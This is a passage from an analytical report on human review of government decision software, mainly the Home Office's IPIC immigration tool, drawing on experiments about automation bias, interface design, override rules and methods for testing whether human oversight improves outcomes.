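An official who sees the system's output before forming a view has no judgment of their own to compare it with, and may look mainly for facts that fit it. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), two experiments in which volunteers judged a series of defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made the volunteers less accurate, particularly when they received it before making their own judgment.

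Recording an early judgment can also make people less open to advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording the answer did not lengthen the task.

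How much harm this stubbornness does depends on whether the caseworker or the tool is right more often. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, a caseworker working alone is wrong in 20, and both are wrong in five. They disagree in 20 cases, and the tool is right in 15 of those. A caseworker who always keeps her first answer makes 20 errors. If she always switched to the tool's answer, she would make 10, and if she could tell which of them was right, she would make only five. Asking for an early judgment shows where she and the tool disagree, but she still needs a good way to decide which answer is right.

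A newer medical trial suggests that the order in which people see the tool's answer and give their own matters less when the tool is accurate and the system helps them compare the two. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups then received a summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians with ordinary reference materials scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, so the trial provides little evidence about tools that are often wrong, or about decisions in which accuracy is hard to define.

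Hiding the machine's answer is harder in IPIC than in these experiments. A file appears in the removals queue only because IPIC has recommended it, so the caseworker knows the answer before opening it. Fingerprint examiners face a similar difficulty with candidate lists. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) put 3,680 altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, moving the true match up or down. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Shuffling a list is a simple way to remove that clue, though the examiner may have to look through more of it. IPIC could similarly mix files recommended for several kinds of action and ask the caseworker which action, if any, fits each one.

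### The effort of saying no

People tend to choose whichever option takes least effort, even when the difference is tiny. When an American health system changed its prescribing software so that patients received a generic drug unless the doctor ticked a box to insist on the brand, the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75% to 98% (Patel et al., 2016). Many doctors probably had no strong preference between two versions of the same drug. An official deciding whether to remove someone from the country should care much more, so an extra click is likely to have less effect.

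Asking people to justify a decision can also change what they decide. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in 47 American medical practices to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for infections that antibiotics don't help. In one group, doctors could still prescribe antibiotics for these infections but had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. The rate of unnecessary prescriptions fell from 23% to 5% in this group and from 24% to 13% in the comparison group.

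IPIC requires reasons for the choice that corrects mistakes, whereas Meeker's team required them for a choice that was usually a mistake. The closest experiment to the IPIC screen is *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to check labels that an AI system had suggested. Some had to correct each error they flagged, while others only had to flag errors. Those who had to make corrections put in less effort and were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The participants were not officials, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers, but as with IPIC, objecting took more work.

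When objecting is nearly impossible, a low number of complaints can hide bad data, as a recent failure at the British border shows. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a watchlist system in which border staff could no longer correct records themselves. The regulator, the ICO, found in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* that staff had no dedicated way to report a wrong record. The Home Office had also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the changes. After the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, staff raised more than 6,500 incidents by March 2026, and about 5,000 incorrect records were removed.

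The Home Office could require caseworkers to give reasons for accepting IPIC's recommendations as well as for rejecting them, but this would take time. Suppose a caseworker spends 7.5 minutes on each file and handles 60 in a 7.5-hour day. If writing a reason takes 90 seconds and only one file in ten needs one, she still gets through about 59. If every file needs one, she gets through 50. She may also start pasting in the same sentence each time, and the Home Office would then learn nothing from the extra work. It would be more useful to require her to name the fact that decided the case, such as "appeal dismissed on 3 March", because a colleague can check it.

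### A number, a category or an instruction

A system can present the same output as a probability, a label such as "high risk", or a recommended action. An official who sees a probability has to decide how much risk is too much. With a label, the system's designers have already made part of that decision, and with a recommended action they have made all of it. The old visa Streaming Tool produced only colours, but at least one manager remembered them as instructions.

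An experiment with emergency calls suggests that the wording of a biased system's advice greatly affects people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Hammaad Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, participants' choices showed no bias against Black or Muslim men. When a biased system told them what to do, they called the police more often for those men. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, they decided as they had without advice.

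Participants in that experiment could read a description of the crisis and form their own view of it. A flag would probably protect less well if the official saw little else. Using flags also reduces the consistency that agencies want, because two officials may respond to the same flag differently.

Numerical scores have drawbacks too, because a precise figure for risk can draw attention away from considerations that have no number attached, such as a defendant's job or children. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, some of whom made simulated bail decisions. Participants who saw a risk score gave more weight to differences in risk when deciding whom to release, and the racial gap in detention widened slightly.

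IPIC shows the official a recommended action. The question in its manuals is whether the system has "appropriately recommended" the person, which makes the recommendation the starting point and the person's circumstances a possible objection to it. A neutral question would be "What should happen next in this case?"

### Showing doubts and reasons

Designers often display a system's confidence level to help officials catch errors. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that people who saw a confidence figure were better at telling when to trust a model, but their decisions became no more accurate. When the model's confidence was low, the people usually didn't know the answer themselves. A confidence display is more likely to help an official who has another source of information, such as the solicitor's letter in the removals case.

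Explanations also have a mixed record. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing problems. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI, but only about 62% of the time with advice from a deliberately biased model. When a picture showed what the model had relied on, accuracy rose only to about 64%, an increase small enough to be due to chance, even though some pictures highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

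Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a plausible account of when explanations help. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made the answer much easier to check. Tracing a highlighted route takes less effort than solving the maze, but a clinician can't check a highlighted patch of an X-ray in the same way.

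IPIC runs on fixed rules and records, so it should be well suited to giving explanations that officials can check. An explanation such as "Recommended because no barrier is recorded; case database last updated 14 months ago" would prompt the caseworker to look for newer information. It would also show a relevant source of uncertainty, because IPIC doesn't estimate a probability and the doubt lies mainly in whether the records are complete and current, and whether the rule suits the case.

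Disclosing a system's criteria creates a security risk. The Home Office has argued that migrants could use the criteria to avoid enforcement, and the Information Commissioner's Office accepted in 2024 that releasing the remaining details would be likely to have that effect. Caseworkers with security clearance could see reasons that the public can't, but a lawyer who later obtains the file might see them too.

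### A second officer and more time

A second person helps only if they work separately. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews in a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews missed as many problems that the aid had not flagged, and followed as many wrong instructions, as the people working alone. Crew members in a cockpit share displays and talk to each other, so the result is evidence against shared review, but it doesn't rule out having two officers each reach a decision before seeing the other's.

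IPIC's checks are more like those in a cockpit. In data-sharing cases, a manager looks at a sample of accepted and rejected files and clicks to approve the decisions, but has already seen what IPIC recommended and what the caseworker did. Privacy International describes no such check for removals in the released material. Reviewing every file separately would double the cost of reviewing, so it is more realistic to reserve separate review for detention or for cases in which the caseworker and the system disagree.

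More time helps most when officials spend it on the right files. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people who had longer to decide were less likely to stay close to a model's suggestion. Giving them more time when the model was uncertain, and telling them why, improved results in cases where the model was uncertain and wrong. Visa officers under CARS already get more time for complex files, but the software chooses those files and sets the amount of time. An IPIC caseworker could instead request extra time that does not count against her output, although a manager with a backlog would have to avoid treating such requests as slowness.

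### Overrides in one direction

Officials who may depart from a system in only one direction can correct only one kind of error. Under an explicit VioGén rule, police may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. The EMRT's restriction was less visible. The tool calculated a harm score of up to 600, which set a minimum period on each device. Someone in the second-highest of five tiers, typically with a six-year sentence, would spend about 12 months on an ankle tag and then 30 on the handheld device. A caseworker could reject the tool's red or green result, but Privacy International found nothing that allowed her to shorten the period because the score was too high.

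The quality check also seems to have been one-sided. A senior officer could send back a caseworker's decision to remove an ankle tag, but for a decision to keep one on, the manuals mention only a report on the outcome and some feedback.

Suppose that in 100 reviews the tool wrongly keeps ten people on ankle tags and wrongly moves six to the handheld device, and that staff can recognise half of each kind of mistake. If staff may correct both kinds, eight errors remain. If they may correct only decisions to remove a tag, 13 remain, and ten of those keep people on a tag for longer than they should be. An agency may prefer the second rule because removing a tag too early can lead to a crime and bad publicity. That is a policy about which errors matter more, and the agency should state and explain it openly, not just build it into the settings of a form.

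### A redesigned IPIC screen

In a redesigned version, the caseworker would open the man's file from a mixed queue, without knowing which action IPIC had recommended. She would read the tabs and choose from a short list that included "no action". The screen would show IPIC's suggestion and the recorded facts behind it only after she had chosen. If her choice differed from the suggestion, she would check those facts and could change her mind before sending the file to a colleague.

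| Change | What it should do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mix files from several kinds of work and ask for the next step before showing the suggestion | Give the caseworker a view of her own and reveal disagreements | Training in more than one kind of work and wider access to sensitive data; she may cling to a wrong first answer |
| Ask for the deciding fact whether she accepts, rejects or holds | Remove the advantage of accepting | About ten of 60 files a day in the earlier example; some reasons will be copied and pasted |
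| Replace "recommended" with the facts that triggered the rule and their dates | Make errors quick to check | Less consistency between caseworkers, and more harm if the criteria leak |
| Add a button for reporting a wrong record, with a named team to fix it | Stop the same error from returning | Staff to handle the reports |
| Allow 20 days to change either answer | Give a wrongful acceptance as long to surface as a wrongful rejection | Slower removals and some missed flights |
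| Send disagreements to a second officer who sees neither answer | Settle them on the evidence, in either direction | One extra officer for every five, if a fifth of files produce a disagreement |

The last figure assumes that a caseworker completes 50 files a day and that ten go to a colleague, who needs nine minutes for each.

The demand for reasons is the easiest of these to change, because the Home Office would only have to extend the existing menu to acceptances. The mixed queue is the riskiest, because no experiment described here tested one on immigration caseworkers and its value depends on how often IPIC is wrong. The Home Office does not appear to have published that figure.

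## How to test whether human review works

A test of IPIC's caseworkers would measure how often IPIC is wrong and what the caseworkers do with both its wrong and its correct recommendations. The EU institutions' privacy regulator, the EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Agencies more often have only the rate at which reviewers agree with the system, which can't show whether review improves outcomes.

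### One agreement rate, three results

Take a tool that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers accept 950 and reverse 50, so the agreement rate is 95%. The result depends on where the 50 reversals fall:

| Where the overrides fall | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the tool's errors | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| At random | 5% | 5% | About 140 |
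| All on its correct outputs | 0% | 5.6% | 150 |

The middle columns show the two rates worth measuring. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the spoiling rate is the share of right outputs that they make wrong. This tool is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so review reduces errors only if the correction rate is more than nine times the spoiling rate. If the tool made only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, the correction rate would have to be more than 49 times the spoiling rate.

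For judges, the equivalent condition was getting more than half of their overrides right. An agency can also use the two rates to find the errors that reviewers let through. It should calculate the rates separately for harsh and lenient outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who corrects most wrongful grants but hardly any wrongful refusals could look average.

### Ability and willingness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal (here, a wrong output) from noise. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the theory to distinguish between how well people can tell signal from noise and how much evidence they want before they act.

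The reviewers below are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones and differ only in how readily they override. The figures use the theory's standard bell curves and the same tool with 100 errors:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Agreement rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to override | 30% | 0.5% | 97% | About 75 |
| In between | 50% | 2% | 93% | 68 |
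| Quick to override | 80% | 11% | 82% | About 120 |

The quick reviewer catches the most errors, but the final decisions still contain more errors than the tool would have made alone. A manager could produce this result by telling everyone to override the tool more often, without making anyone better at the job. Improving reviewers' ability requires other changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons people miss signs of trouble.

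### Deciding the case again

An agency can estimate the two rates by giving a sample of closed files to experienced officials who see neither the software's output nor the original decision. If their answer differs from the software's, the software may have been wrong, and the agency can check how the original reviewer responded.

The sample has to be large because errors are rare. Two hundred files from the tool above would contain about 20 errors. If reviewers corrected ten of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

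The second officials make mistakes too. If they wrongly disagreed with 5% of the tool's right outputs, then across 1,000 files they would add 45 false errors to the 100 real ones. The agency can reduce this problem by sending disagreements to a panel. It should also have pairs of officials separately decide some of the same files without the software, to learn how often they differ.

Baum and Laux draw a distinction that complicates testing reviewers without the system. Some people form a judgment alongside a system, while others think through it, like a surgeon who sees a patient's organs through images overlaid on the body. A caseworker who has relied on interview summaries for a year may read a raw transcript badly. Testing her without the summary would then show how well she works alone, rather than how well she works with the summaries she normally uses.

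### Planting errors

Airports test their X-ray screeners by adding pictures of guns and bombs to the images of real bags. At American airports, managers must check each screener's results every month and retrain anyone who falls below a target. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors, found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no results in 2013. The Transportation Security Administration had also not analysed the results nationally to improve training. It accepted GAO's recommendations on both points.

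Planted threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images containing planted threats. They found that 34% of the images had a badly placed object or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of those of bags. Screeners at the airport normally caught 88% of planted threats, but some may have learned to recognize signs that an image was fake rather than the threat itself.

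People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting extra ones makes screeners more alert. Their scores on planted targets are therefore a less reliable measure of how they handle real threats, but the extra alertness helps security. Planted targets also give screeners feedback, which they would otherwise seldom get. Officials who review a good risk tool need such feedback too.

The share of planted threats that a screener catches is only a correction rate. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100%, so a fair test must also count the harmless bags the screener stops.

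ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. An immigration office could attach a wrong recommendation to an invented file and see which reviewers object. If it used a real person's file, it would have to withdraw the recommendation before it took effect. The planted mistakes would also have to be as subtle as real ones, because a reviewer who catches a wrong date of birth may still overlook a missing human rights claim. The fault that showed Allegheny County's hotline staff wrong scores was an accidental test of this kind, with the advantage that nobody had designed the errors to be found.

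### Hiding the output from some officials

An agency can also choose at random which officials see the software's output, much as the Dane County trial chose at random the cases in which a judge saw it. This measures how much the software improves officials' decisions, whereas the correction and spoiling rates measure how much officials improve on the software's output. An agency could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

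To test the official's contribution by the same method, the agency would have to let some outputs take effect without review. That is easier to defend for visa approvals than for detention.

Trials must be large to detect small improvements. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 cases in each group, far more than the Dane County analysis had. They would also need to know which decisions were wrong, but the selective labels problem often prevents this.

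### Reading the override log

Keeping an override log takes little extra work if officials already record their reasons. In its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to record what reviewers did to challenge an output and what they considered. But an override log lists only the cases in which somebody objected, so the agency must also sample cases in which reviewers agreed with the system.

Suppose auditors check all 50 overrides in the first example and find that 40 were right and ten wrong. They then check a fifth of the 950 agreements (190 files) and find 12 errors, which suggests about 60 among all the agreements. On this estimate, the reviewers corrected 40 of the tool's roughly 100 errors and made ten of its roughly 900 correct outputs wrong, leaving about 70 errors. Checking only the overrides would have shown that reviewers were right four times out of five when they overrode the tool,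 but not that they missed most of its errors.

A log contains only what officials record. British police often failed to record their face searches at all, and when Catalan prison staff adjust their answers to get the rating they want, the log shows no override.

### When nobody learns the truth

All four methods are harder to use when no later event shows who was right. An asylum official who disbelieves a claimant may never find out whether the story was true. Appeals help a little, but they cover only people who were refused and managed to appeal, and the judge may not know the truth either.

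| Method | What it can show about asylum credibility | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding again without the output | Whether officials reach the same view independently | Whether the shared view is right |
| Planting errors | Whether officials notice a fact that the tester changed or removed | Whether they judge honest and dishonest accounts correctly |
| Hiding the output at random | Whether the software changes refusal rates | Whether the change is an improvement |
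| Auditing the log | Whether reasons rest on the evidence in the file | Whether the evidence is true |

Planting errors is the best test for these cases because the tester knows what is wrong. If a tester removes from a summary the fact that the neighbour saw the photograph, everyone can agree that the summary is incomplete, whatever they think of the claimant. Having other officials decide the case again is a useful second test. If a reviewer disbelieved a woman after reading a faulty summary, but three officials working separately all believe her, the agency has good reason to reopen her case.

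### What agencies have published

No court, police force, prison service or immigration authority appears to have published both rates for its own reviewers. The TSA comes closest to testing its reviewers routinely, but it keeps its target score secret, and GAO judged the results too incomplete to publish as national results. The Home Office published a trial of its asylum summaries, but specialists had removed the faulty ones before caseworkers saw them.

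Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect regulators to use checklists, experiments or both. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. An overseer could pass such a checklist and still have no time to check anything. Experiments would reveal that, but they need specialist staff, their findings may not carry over from one setting to another, and they may need repeating when the software or the staff change. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but prescribes no test of it. An opinion piece in *The Parliament Magazine* urged the EU to make such tests compulsory under the Act.

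### Green's argument

The best-known case for compulsory evidence comes from Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" involvement. None requires an agency to test how people work with a tool before adopting it. His argument has three steps:

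1. People can't reliably provide the oversight that these policies ask of them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed tools look safe, and they move the blame from agency leaders and suppliers to front-line staff.
3. An agency should therefore have to justify using the tool at all and show that the proposed oversight works. The public or an elected body should then approve or reject the plan.

For the first step, Green cites evidence that people accept bad advice, reject good advice, and remain prone to automation bias after training. In one study of live face recognition in London, police judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were. He also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" to describe how agencies buy software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

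Later findings support a weaker version of this claim. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than their tool, but some did better, and reviewers of EU passenger data rejected most of the matches they checked. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny staff overrode many errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed.

Bainbridge's irony also applies less when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A clerk with a passport number can see that the matching software has mixed up two people, even if the clerk is no better at matching than the software. Reviewers can sometimes catch the software's errors, but an agency should not assume that its own staff can.

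Another reply is that human review of a tool should be compared with officials working without software. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a tool alone makes 100 errors, the tool with human review makes 140, and the same officials working alone would make 200. Review adds 40 errors to the tool's results, but the agency still makes 60 fewer than it would without the tool. Green's proposal allows for this, because it calls for evidence that the tool improves human decisions. But without that evidence, its default is to leave most sensitive decisions to people, whose error rate may be just as unknown. Green answers that an agency that rejects a tool can still reform its work in other ways.

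### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

Green's main example for the second step is *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving sentences, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had made no difference to it. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so courts have no reason to use scores that may not change any. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use, instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

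He uses the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit as an example of how blame is assigned. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than face recognition, and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the force's leaders had chosen to use it.

The British inspection of face searches partly supports Green, since it found weaknesses in the human checks that the police had been confident about. The law may encourage such confidence. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that the AI Act relies on human oversight partly to build trust, so that people and organisations will adopt AI.

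Green's survey covers only what policies contain, so it can't show what agencies would have done without them. A police force might have bought the same software and given nobody the job of checking it. A promise of review also gives inspectors and courts a commitment they can hold the agency to. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams changed the rules for the whole police force, so the blame didn't fall only on the detective.

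Showing that human review works would not fully answer Green's objection. He argues that perfect reviewers would still help to legitimise tools that are unjust even when accurate, and he includes police face recognition among them. Anyone who thinks accurate face recognition is acceptable will reject that example, whatever the tests show.

### What Green would require

Under Green's proposal, an agency first asks whether using the tool would be too harmful to allow. If not, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. It should not use an untrustworthy tool for a decision that needs a lot of judgment. If the decision needs little judgment and the tool is trustworthy, the tool may largely take over. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the tool helps them.

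The agency would then test the tool with members of the public in a laboratory, repeat the test with its own officials, and keep monitoring those officials after adopting the tool, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval, since city departments there need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

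Laboratory results may not hold in real working conditions, such as a Friday night shift, so it would be sensible to also run a small pilot with planted errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Democratic approval is a weaker safeguard for people who can't vote. A council might reject cameras that film its own residents, but visa applicants and most detained migrants can't vote out a government that approves a bad tool for use on them.

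### Checks on the overseers

The people who run the tests also need to be checked. In 2023, Johann Laux proposed that governments build distrust into oversight, an idea he took from Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust because their institutions assume that office-holders may fail. Laux applies it both to officials who can change a decision as it is made and to auditors who check it afterwards. Either may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives; an auditor may, for example, hope that the agency will hire him again.

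Laux sets out six principles:

- Agencies should justify the oversight they choose, ideally with tests of the overseers' skill and motivation.
- Auditors should serve limited terms, so that they don't come to depend on the organisations they audit.
- Groups should make some decisions, because one person may be biased or corrupt.
- No single oversight body should have unchecked power.
- People should be able to appeal, and overseers should answer for failures.
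- Agencies should publish how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

Laux largely supports Green's demand for evidence, at least where people can agree on what counts as a good result. But he warns that a test of fairness can give a false sense of certainty, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

The principles can also conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to learn a complicated system. The benefit of group decisions depends on the group's size and voting rule. Laux doubts that two people, the number the AI Act requires for a face match, are enough to gain much from pooling their judgments. The "in between" reviewer in the earlier table left 68 errors. If two such reviewers worked independently and both had to agree before overriding, about 75 would remain, because an error by the system would stand if either reviewer missed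 it. A majority vote among three working independently would leave about 51 but require three times as many staff.
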